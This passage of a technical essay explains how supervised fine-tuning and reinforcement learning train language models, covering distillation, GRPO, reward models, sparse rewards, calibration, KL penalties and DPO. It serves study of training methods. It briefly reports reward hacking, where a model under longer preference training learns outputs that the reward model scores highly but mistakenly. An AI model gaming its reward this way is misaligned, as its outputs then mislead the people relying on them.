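Both student models had already had some post-training, so the gains are on top of ordinary instruction tuning. Yan and colleagues' student improved least on GPQA, the science test, which they note relies heavily on stored knowledge. Guha and colleagues' student gained far more on the same test, but it started at about the level of guessing. Its score on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard specialist questions, fell from 12.7 to 10.2.

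Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) broke such gains down by problem difficulty in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's traces and tested it on the 30 AIME problems from 2024. With 1,000 traces, accuracy rose from 14 per cent to 93 on the medium problems and from 1 per cent to 28 on the hard ones. A public model trained from the same starting point on about a million traces reached 65 per cent on the hard problems. Accuracy on the four hardest problems stayed at or near zero. Some of this pattern results from how Sun and colleagues defined the medium problems, as those that lightly fine-tuned models usually solve. The overall score, which doesn't depend on that definition, rose from 14.6 per cent to 55.7.

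The subject of the traces hardly mattered. Training on a thousand traces about algebra, logic puzzles or geometry raised accuracy on the medium problems to around 90 per cent in each case. Shorter traces and traces in the style of Google's Gemini gave worse results, and with only 100 traces the model fell below its starting point. The student seems to have learned a way of working more than any mathematics. Under LIMA's definition that might count as a format, but a habit of checking each step also affects how many answers are right, so learning a format can matter a great deal for reasoning tasks.

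There is a simple account of what this training aims at. Suppose a developer wants the student's distribution over whole responses, $p_S$, to match the teacher's, $p_T$. Yan and colleagues start from the KL divergence between the two and drop the part that depends only on the teacher, which leaves

$$-\sum_{y} p_T(y\mid x)\,\log p_S(y\mid x)$$

Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so the developer samples one, ŷ, from the teacher. This reduces the loss to −log p_S(ŷ|x), the ordinary SFT loss. The ideal student is therefore a copy of the teacher in the same sense that an ideal base model is a copy of its corpus.

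Training on a single sample can move the student's probabilities away from the teacher's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.05 and the student gives it 0.6, the student's probability should fall, but SFT raises it whenever the token appears in a sampled trace. These errors would cancel over many samples of the same response, but developers usually have only a few.

Another difficulty is that the student learns to continue the teacher's reasoning but in use has to continue its own. Yan and colleagues had their fine-tuned student answer 50,000 of its own training questions, limiting each answer to one and a half times the length of the teacher's. The student exceeded the limit on 15,000 of them. They then kept the first part of each of these answers, had the teacher finish it, and trained the student on the combined text. This produced small gains of 0.3 points on AIME 2025 and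 0.8 on GPQA.

Very small student models can do much worse. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on long DeepSeek traces often got stuck repeating itself, which accounted for more than 60 per cent of its wrong answers. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* also warns that demonstrations too far from what a model would write itself can lead to superficial imitation.

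Guha and colleagues' student model averaged 55.3 over twelve tests, while two comparable models that other developers had trained with RL averaged 52.9 and 51.6. At this size, fine-tuning on enough good transcripts worked at least as well as RL. But the transcripts came from QwQ-32B, which got much of its skill from large-scale RL, so the student depended indirectly on rewards even though it never received any.

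### Dialogues before post-training

Comparisons of a model before and after SFT usually attribute the earlier model's behavior to training on raw text. Mid-training makes that attribution unreliable because its data often include text formatted as instructions, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes. The term "mid-training" has no agreed definition and, according to *OctoThinker* (2025), reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the practice is now widespread in leading systems.

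In *EngGPT2* (2026), mid-training barely differs from SFT because it uses the same kind of data. The developers assembled this data from public post-training and reasoning datasets. They put every sample into the model's chat template, the fixed layout that marks who is speaking, and kept the reasoning separate from the final answer.

A base model from 2026 may therefore have seen many dialogues and worked solutions. If 1,000 examples turn such a model into a good assistant, that is weaker evidence of what raw text can teach than LIMA's result was, because LIMA's base model dated from early 2023. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reduced this problem in most of their experiments by using each model as it stood at the end of its first training stage. Mid-training also means that Piper and her commenter can both be right about the same tokens, since a worked solution in that phase is both a curated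 example and ordinary next-token training data.

### SFT on the five tests

By the first three tests, SFT is still next-token prediction on better-chosen text, except in hybrids like Yan and colleagues' last step, where the model writes part of the text itself. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) class SFT as imitation of demonstrations, but also show that it can be rewritten as RL with an unusual reward.

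On the fourth test, SFT differs only because of its corpus, but the difference can be as large as the one a reward makes. If a curator deletes the 70 per cent of answers that are wrong in the earlier example, the best predictor of the remaining answers gives the right answer a probability of 1, as does the best model under RL with no penalty for drift.

SFT most clearly passes the fifth test, which concerns what the trained model can do. Guha and colleagues used the pre-training loss to raise the student's score on competition mathematics from 8 to 53 per cent. That is a large change in practical ability, even if the student already had most of what it needed. The result therefore counts against Harper's inference from "next-token prediction" to fixed limits, but it does not support the premise that later training works by a different kind of signal. Support for that premise has to come from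 RL.

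## How reinforcement learning changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning needs a response to copy, while reinforcement learning needs only a prompt and a way to score what the model writes.

### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, describes one step of reinforcement learning. The training program picks 32 questions, and the model writes 16 responses to each, of up to 32,768 tokens. A checker scores the responses. The program compares each score with the others for the same question, then adjusts the weights.

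Apart from the KL penalty, training tries to raise the expected reward,

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, x for a prompt, y for a whole response and r for its score. The program needs the gradient of J, the direction in which changing the weights raises J fastest. Nobody can list every possible response, but calculus offers a way round. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

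$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

This is the policy gradient. The right-hand side is an average over responses that the model writes, so a few samples give an unbiased estimate. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* points out that SFT also uses the term after r. In reinforcement learning, though, the model writes y, and the score sets the size and sign of the update.

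In practice, programs first subtract a baseline from each score. This leaves the average gradient pointing the same way but makes the estimate less noisy. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to supply the baseline. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses the average score of the group instead and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

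$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result, called the advantage, replaces the raw score in the update. If one response in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one gets about −0.38. If four are correct, each correct response gets 1 and each wrong one gets −1. A rare success therefore counts for more than a common one. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), discusses this bias.

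DeepSeek set the strength of the KL penalty, β, to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. A penalty this weak slows the model's drift but barely changes which model would be optimal.

### Where the scores come from

In RLHF, the reward model supplies the score. InstructGPT's reward model, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), learned from each human comparison of two responses through the loss

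$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the response people preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the reward model scores the two responses 1.2 and 0.4, it gives the human choice a probability of 0.69, for a loss of 0.37. So a reward model is itself a predictor, of judgements instead of tokens. DeepSeek built 66,000 preference pairs for R1 by having an earlier model judge each pair four times and keeping only the pairs with a clear winner.

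A reward model only approximates people's preferences, and training favours whatever responses it scores highly, even when the score is mistaken. Researchers call this reward hacking. DeepSeek found that longer training on preference scores could cause reward hacking, and used those scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage.

In RLVR, a checking program replaces the reward model. DeepSeek used only rules of this kind to train R1-Zero, the version of R1 that had no SFT, and gave equal weight to correctness and the required layout. For R1 itself, it added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language, because the reasoning tended to mix English and Chinese. This slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept the reward to make the reasoning more readable.

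A person or a test suite can score a model's output without supplying a target text. A person can often say which of two essays is better without being able to write either, and a test suite can reject a program without containing a correct one.

### Three possible answers

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question. It gives A a probability of 0.70, B 0.25 and C 0.05, and only C is correct. The table shows how strongly each kind of training raises or lowers the three logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities.

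| | A (wrong) | B (wrong) | C (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| SFT on a transcript containing C | −0.70 | −0.25 | +0.95 |
| RL, expected gradient | −0.035 | −0.0125 | +0.0475 |
| RL, one group with five As, two Bs and one C | −0.078 | −0.031 | +0.109 |

Here SFT treats whole answers as it treats single tokens, pushing the target up by 1 minus its probability and each other answer down by its own probability. In RL with a score of 1 for C and 0 for the others, the expected push on answer k is $p_k(r_k-J)$, where J is the average score, here 0.05. The two gradients point in exactly the same direction, but the RL gradient is one twentieth as large. The last row, which uses scores with the group average subtracted but not divided by the standard deviation, shows how a single group can give a larger step in roughly the same direction.

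The factor of twenty arises because SFT shows the model C every time, while the model produces C on its own only one time in twenty. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write the SFT gradient more generally as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for reproducing the transcript, divided by the response's probability. They think this division harms SFT because the least likely responses produce the largest updates. When they cancelled it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability, a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model averaged 31.6 on five tests, compared with 18.0 after ordinary SFT and 15.9 before either kind of training.

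A higher learning rate would not remove the difference, since the ratio between the two gradients changes from question to question. If C had a probability of 0.5, the RL gradient would be half the size of the SFT gradient. The SFT gradient is largest on questions where the right answer is least likely, while the RL gradient with this reward is largest where the model is right half the time. GRPO narrows the gap by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. With large groups, the gradient on C in the example would be about 0.22.

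SFT and RL push in the same directions only because there is one correct answer. Suppose B is also correct, but the transcript contains C. SFT still pushes B down by 0.25, while the expected RL gradient becomes −0.21 on A, +0.175 on B and +0.035 on C. RL therefore avoids SFT's mistake of penalizing a correct answer that isn't in the transcript. It also pushes B up five times as hard as C, because the model was already five times as likely to produce B.

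### When every response fails

With eight samples, the chance that at least one is C is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent. In the other 66 per cent of groups, all the scores are equal, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when every response is correct. *I-SDPO* (2026) gives the probability of an all-wrong group as $(1-p)^K$ for K samples with success probability p, which is still 18.5 per cent when p is 0.1 and K is 16.

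If C had a probability of zero, RL would learn nothing from the question, however many samples it drew. SFT would still raise C's logit by 1. A real network never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, but if the probability were one in a billion, RL would in practice never sample that answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was too hard for the model to succeed even once.

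This affects part of the data in more successful runs too. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) took 2,000 competition problems and found 147 that a small Qwen model failed in all 64 attempts. After 1,200 steps of GRPO on the full set, the model still failed more than three quarters of those 147 in all eight attempts. It solved the rest at least once, presumably because practice on other problems had improved it.

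Zhu and Han then put part of a stronger model's solution in the prompt. Without this hint, the model solved 2.2 per cent of the hard problems in at least one of eight attempts. With a quarter of the solution, it solved 34 per cent. They trained on 128 of these problems, shortening the hints as the model improved. The resulting model averaged 47.3 on nine benchmarks, compared with 44.3 for a model trained with ordinary RL on all 2,000 problems. The stronger model's text was never a training target, but it still supplied information that the reward could not.

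Easier practice problems can have the same effect without a teacher. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* showed that ordinary training fails on this type of planning task. The model never succeeded with GRPO or with any of three methods meant to help with sparse rewards. It began to succeed when they replaced half the training set with graphs that had five branches of five nodes each, without changing the algorithm. But graphs with only two branches did not help, because the model learned to try two branches and stop.

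A model that fails a hard task every time can still learn it, but not from the reward for that task alone. Something else, such as related practice, a hint or earlier training on text, must make a first success likely enough to occur. SFT doesn't need this because someone has already found the answer.

### Training on wrong answers

SFT lowers the probability of wrong answers only as a side effect of raising that of the chosen answer, whereas RL can act on a wrong answer directly. If the model samples A and the program scores it −1, the update pushes A by −0.30, B by +0.25 and C by +0.05. Most of the increase goes to B, which is also wrong, because the score shows only that A was wrong. When the model samples B, the update pushes B down too. Averaged over all samples, penalising only the wrong answers gives the same gradient as rewarding only the right one.

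Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested the two halves separately by training two Qwen models on 7,500 maths problems, using only the models' correct responses in some runs and only the incorrect ones in others. Training on incorrect responses alone brought the 4-billion-parameter model to 94.0 per cent on the MATH test, against 93.9 for full GRPO. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Training on correct responses alone improved single answers but left the model worse than before training when k was above 8, whereas the model trained on incorrect responses alone kept up with or beat the original up to k = 256.

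Since the two halves have the same average gradient, this difference must come from using a few samples at a time and from how the code scales the updates. Rewarding a sampled success lowers the probability of every other answer, including other correct ones. Penalizing a sampled failure raises the probability of all the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. Penalizing failures therefore works well only if the alternatives are good, and Qwen models are strong at mathematics before RL begins.

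### One score for thousands of tokens

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. With a single final score, GRPO gives every token in the response the same advantage. If a solution contains a mistake, corrects it and ends with the right answer, the update makes both the mistake and the correction more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty steps also gets full marks.

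Training still works because these errors tend to cancel. If a phrase occurs equally often in good and bad responses, training raises its probability in some samples and lowers it in others, while a step that is more common in good responses becomes more likely over many samples. Longer responses require more samples, because a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit however long the response is. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on this credit assignment problem, gives typical lengths of about 500 tokens for easy maths and over 30,000 for hard competition problems. In one setup for software tasks, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. When such a run fails, a single bad command near the start gets the same penalty as dozens of sensible ones after it.

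Some methods score the intermediate steps. *DeepSeekMath* tested one in which a reward model scores each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. Another, VinePPO, restarts the model from points within a response and checks whether its success rate changes after each step. On an easy version of the graph task, which the model already solved about 20 per cent of the time, Prakash and Buvanesh found that VinePPO needed fewer iterations than GRPO, although each iteration took longer. On the hard version, none of the restarts succeeded, so every step got a score of zero and VinePPO could not help the model reach a first success.

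SFT avoids this problem by giving a target at every position. It does not distinguish the important tokens either, and trains on a transcript's padding the same way it trains on the key step. But this does little harm if the whole transcript is good.

### Data that change with the model

An SFT corpus stays the same during training, but RL's training text changes after every update. The model begins to succeed occasionally on questions it had always failed, and questions it has mastered stop contributing to training. The model also trains on its current mistakes instead of those of an earlier version.

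*DeepSeekMath* compares two methods that differ only in which model generated the training responses. Both kept only the correct responses and trained on them as in supervised fine-tuning. One took all its responses from the starting model, and the other took them from the current model throughout training. The two did about equally well at first, when the models were nearly identical, but the second was clearly ahead later on. Neither method penalised wrong answers, so fresh data are the likely reason for the gap, although the comparison covered only one small model and two benchmarks.

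Most RL is only approximately on-policy. For R1, DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, so by the time the model trained on the last batch, it had been updated 15 times since generating the text. GRPO corrects for this by weighting each response by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and it limits how much that ratio can affect the update.

### What the output probabilities mean afterwards

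A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent sure. Next-token training encourages calibration because the best predictor matches the frequencies in its text. A reward for correctness alone encourages certainty instead. If A has a 70 per cent chance of being the right answer and B has a 30 per cent chance, a model gets the highest average reward by always answering A. It would then give A a probability of 1 despite being wrong 30 per cent of the time. A strong KL penalty would preserve some of the starting model's uncertainty, because the optimum then resembles a Bayesian update of that model, but the penalty at DeepSeek's setting would preserve almost none.

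The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an early example. On multiple-choice exam questions, the probabilities that pre-trained GPT-4 gave to the options closely matched how often those options were right. The match was much worse after post-training. OpenAI did not say which part of post-training was responsible.

The same report gives an example of what a model can gain in exchange. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids wrong answers that sound familiar, such as "You can't teach an old dog new tricks". The base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5. The version trained with RLHF did much better, though OpenAI had not checked whether the test had leaked into the RLHF data. Matching the frequencies in text makes a model calibrated about what people write, which is a good guide to the truth only where people usually write the truth.

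In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose a theory of why base models are calibrated and test it in more than 650 evaluations. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment based on that confidence alone, such as always lowering 70 per cent to 60, would reduce its next-token loss. Pre-training should already have made any such adjustment that is easy to learn. As predicted, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and many post-trained models were overconfident.

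The theory covers SFT too, because SFT uses the same loss. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and the SFT-only version were better calibrated than the version also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which was significantly miscalibrated. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without sampling new ones, so the comparison tests the effect of changing the objective, not of using on-policy data. Base models can also be miscalibrated. When they reasoned step by step on maths problems, they were underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but many samples disagreed with it.

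*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tests RLVR more directly. During GRPO training, the confidence of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rose even on questions it got wrong, and a measure of its calibration error on AIME problems rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Most of the error was therefore present before this round of RL.

### Rewards for calibration

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write down a confidence q between 0 and 1 after each answer, and used the reward

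$$r=a-(q-a)^2$$

where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and its value there is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its chances honestly. The choice of penalty matters. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the squared one, an answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0.

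Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. Calibration error here is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

| | Base model | Correctness reward | Correctness and confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
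| Accuracy, six other tests | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other tests | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Training with the correctness reward reduced calibration error on HotpotQA, which supplied the training questions, and increased it on other questions. Both results fit a model that claims near-certainty about every answer. Its calibration error was almost exactly its share of wrong answers, 37 per cent on HotpotQA and 46 per cent elsewhere, so its calibration improved on HotpotQA only because it gave more right answers. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

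Damani and colleagues' reward reduced accuracy by less than one point, but *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that existing calibration methods did reduce it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) identifies which rewards encourage both accuracy and calibration, and shows that others lead to overconfidence or underconfidence. The confidence a model writes as a number can be accurate even when its token probabilities are not. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) does not use a written number, and instead rewards correct responses for agreeing with others in their group and incorrect ones for disagreeing. This reward affects the spread of the model's answers, which is closer to what Nakkiran and colleagues measured.

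Developers can also repair calibration after training. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a 12-billion-parameter base model from Google to adjust the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose calibration error fell from 21.2 to 7.0 per cent.

Rewarding correctness alone therefore causes the loss of calibration, and RL with a different reward can avoid it. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, q is again a prediction, this time of whether the model's own answer is right. The model learns to make that prediction from scores on its own outputs rather than by imitating text.

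## Proofs that one kind of training can be rewritten as the other

Researchers have found several ways to rewrite the formulas for SFT as those for RL, and vice versa. Some proofs concern the gradient at a single training step. Others concern the optimum, the model that training would reach with unlimited data and a network able to represent any set of probabilities. Each proof assumes conditions that real training often doesn't meet.

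### Supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues' description of SFT as a policy gradient rests on a short derivation, which Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, set out in full. Let P(y|x) be the distribution that the demonstrations come from. Multiplying and dividing by the model's own probability π turns an average over demonstrations into an average over responses that the model would write:

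$$\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{P(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

If each prompt x has one fixed demonstration y*, then P is 1 for y* and 0 for every other response. The right-hand side becomes a policy gradient in which the reward is 1/π(y*|x) for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for any other response. The identity also requires the model to assign the demonstration a nonzero probability, which a language model always does.

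Unlike an ordinary RL reward, this one depends on how likely the model was to write the response, and it falls as the model learns. A model that produces y* with probability π receives 1/π each time, so its average reward is exactly 1 before, during and after training. SFT therefore can't be maximising this reward. The formulas match at each step if the weight 1/π is held fixed, but that does not give SFT and RL a common goal.

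*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* points out that a developer could in principle carry out supervised learning by sampling until the model happened to write the demonstration, and only then updating the model. No one could train a model this way in practice, because a 300-token demonstration with a typical probability of 0.5 per token would take about 10⁹⁰ attempts.

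Wu and colleagues regard the weight 1/π as a defect. They correct it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability, and this did much better than SFT in mathematics. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that the benefit depends on the subject. The table gives average scores after training on 10,000 examples, using a Qwen model for mathematics and an older Llama model for medicine.

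| | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.6 | 31.4 |
| SFT | 16.7 | 33.4 |
| SFT with Wu and colleagues' correction | 27.8 | 29.2 |
| The same correction with a KL penalty | 28.8 | 42.0 |

In medicine, the correction left the model worse than before training, though with 100,000 examples it overtook SFT. Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to drift from the starting model, so they added the penalty. The correction may also have slowed the learning of new facts. The model gives low probabilities to tokens that state facts it does not know, and the correction shrinks the updates for those tokens. The weight that looks like a defect from the standpoint of RL also lets SFT teach a model things it would almost never have written.

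Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect the two methods through the objective instead of the gradient. They show that SFT on curated data maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. Suppose the responses come from some source π_ref, and a curator keeps the ones that score 1 and discards the ones that score 0. If the source could have produced anything the model might write, the model's expected reward J is an average over the source's responses, each weighted by u = π_θ/π_ref. For any positive u, u is at least 1 + ln u, so

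$$J(\theta)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[r(x,y)\left(1+\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

On the right-hand side, training can change only the log-probability of the responses that passed the filter, and SFT maximises that.

The bound can be very loose. If the source is right 5 per cent of the time and the model matches it, the reward and the bound are both 0.05. If the model then improves until it is always right, the reward rises to 1 but the bound rises only to 0.20. This doesn't matter for a single question with one right answer, because the reward and the bound rise together. But when a network can do better on some questions only by doing worse on others, maximising the bound may not maximise the reward. Qin and Springenberg reweight the examples to tighten the bound, and report that the resulting method scores 66.7 per cent on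 AIME 2024.

### Reinforcement learning as likelihood

The rewriting also works in the other direction. Let p be the probability that the model's response to a question is correct, added up over all the correct responses. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is p, and

$$\nabla p \;=\; p\,\nabla\ln p \;=\; p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\big|\;y\text{ correct}\big]$$

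The average on the right is the SFT gradient on the model's own correct answers. On average, an RL step therefore points in the same direction as an SFT step on those answers, and its size is proportional to the success rate. This requires a right-or-wrong reward, responses from the current model, and a model that sometimes succeeds.

The factor p matters once there is more than one question. If a program pools every correct response and trains on all of them equally, easy questions supply more examples, and the average step is exactly that of RL. If it gives each question the same total weight, it maximises the average of ln p instead of the average of p. For example, going from 1 to 2 per cent on a hard question raises the average of ln p as much as going from 50 to 100 per cent on an easy one, but it raises the average of p only a fiftieth as much.

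The emphasis on hard questions is weaker in practice, because a program has to skip any question for which no sample is correct. The formula in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* gives a question with a 5 per cent success rate 20 times its weight in plain RL if sampling is unlimited, but about 6.7 times with eight samples. The paper finds no strong reason to prefer the logarithm. When a question has several correct answers, maximising ln p is also not maximum likelihood in the usual sense, because no particular answer is the target.

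### The KL penalty as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the KL penalty in RLHF changes what kind of problem it is. Define a target distribution

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where π₀ is the starting model and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for r and putting the result into the RL objective gives

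$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Training cannot change Z. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when the model equals π*. The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood.

For the model that gives three answers probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, with a reward of 1 for the last and 0 for the others, the targets are:

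| | A (wrong) | B (wrong) | C (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Target, β = 1 | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.125 |
| Target, β = 0.1 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.999 |

A stays 2.8 times as likely as B in every row because both get the same reward. As β approaches zero, the target becomes the starting model restricted to its highest-scoring answers. A developer could sample from that distribution without training by drawing answers from the starting model and discarding the wrong ones, which here would take an average of 20 draws per correct answer. So on a single question, the ideal result of RL with a weak penalty is something the starting model could already produce, but slowly. The argument does not cover how training on one question affects answers to another.

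With no penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, so if there is a single best response, the model produces nothing else. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. They also point to a method that moves a model towards a target distribution without RL and gets results comparable to RL with a penalty. From these two points, they conclude that RL is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models.

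That conclusion has held up poorly for tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek trained R1 with a penalty close to zero. Gan and colleagues used no penalty in their GRPO runs, and a small Qwen model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 46.5 to 66.0. Putting all the probability on one answer does little harm when users need only one correct solution, but it would ruin a model that people use to write stories. The argument holds up better for RLHF, its original subject.

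Korbak and colleagues' view also allows a precise comparison of RL with SFT. SFT minimises the KL divergence from the data to the model, while RL with a penalty minimises the divergence from the model to its target. If the network could match its target exactly, the direction would make no difference. When it can't, SFT heavily penalises giving low probability to anything in the data, so the model tends to spread its probability widely and produce some text that the data exclude. RL penalises producing text that the target makes unlikely, so the model tends to concentrate on part of the target and neglect the rest.

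The Bayesian result describes a run that has converged. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats it as only suggestive about real runs, because an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. The Bayesian result's formal guarantee probably does not extend to early stopping.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to aim for the RLHF optimum with a supervised loss and no RL. Their method, DPO, uses the formula for π* in reverse. Any model π is the optimum for some reward, namely

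$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where π_ref is the model before preference training. Reward models usually turn the difference between two rewards into a preference probability with the logistic function σ, an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the awkward term with Z cancels. Let ρ(y) be the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response, π_θ(y|x) divided by π_ref(y|x). What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

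$$-\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ln\rho(y_w)-\ln\rho(y_l)]\big)$$

As before, $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Developers use the same loss to train reward models, but here the language model's own log-probabilities replace the reward. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is largest for pairs that the model ranks incorrectly.

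Suppose people prefer C to A 73.1 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C's reward is then 1 higher than A's, because σ(1) = 0.731. With β = 1, the average DPO loss is lowest when the ratio of C's probability to A's has grown by a factor of e, from 0.071 to 0.194. The target for β = 1 in the table above has the same ratio, 0.125/0.645. DPO reaches this ratio using a fixed list of comparisons, without a separate reward model or new responses.

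If people always preferred C, the implied difference in reward would be infinite, and the loss would keep falling however far apart the two probabilities moved. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which this often left even the preferred responses with almost no probability.

Yang and colleagues also claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response the higher probability. The example doesn't meet this condition, because people prefer C but the optimum makes A about five times as likely. DPO and RLHF still give the same ratio, and Rafailov and colleagues don't use the condition in their algebra, so the theorem seems too strong. The example supports a more modest point from Yang and colleagues, that a model can reach the optimum of either method and still be more likely to produce the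 responses people like less.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) raise a more serious problem in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. Rafailov and colleagues assume in their derivation that training can set the probability of every response separately, but changing a real network's weights changes the probabilities of many responses at once. Gopalan and colleagues' smallest counterexample has three responses, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single adjustable number θ. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. The model starts with equal probabilities, and nearly all the comparisons in the data are between the first and third responses.

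DPO then raises θ, because that is the only way to put the first response above the third. This lowers the probability of the second response, the best of the three, and the average reward falls. RL with the true reward would lower θ. The true reward and the network are the same for both methods, but DPO's result depends on which pairs people happened to compare. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers but far more possible responses, so the assumption fails for it too.

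### Why checking can be easier than generating

If preference training and RL can share an optimum, it is puzzling that RL, the more complicated method, usually works better. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that offline training, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, and online training, which uses a reward model and fresh samples, give the same result when the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of rewards and optimisation is perfect. The reward model is trained only on the same comparisons, and sampling from the language model adds no new human judgements, so online training can only lose information.

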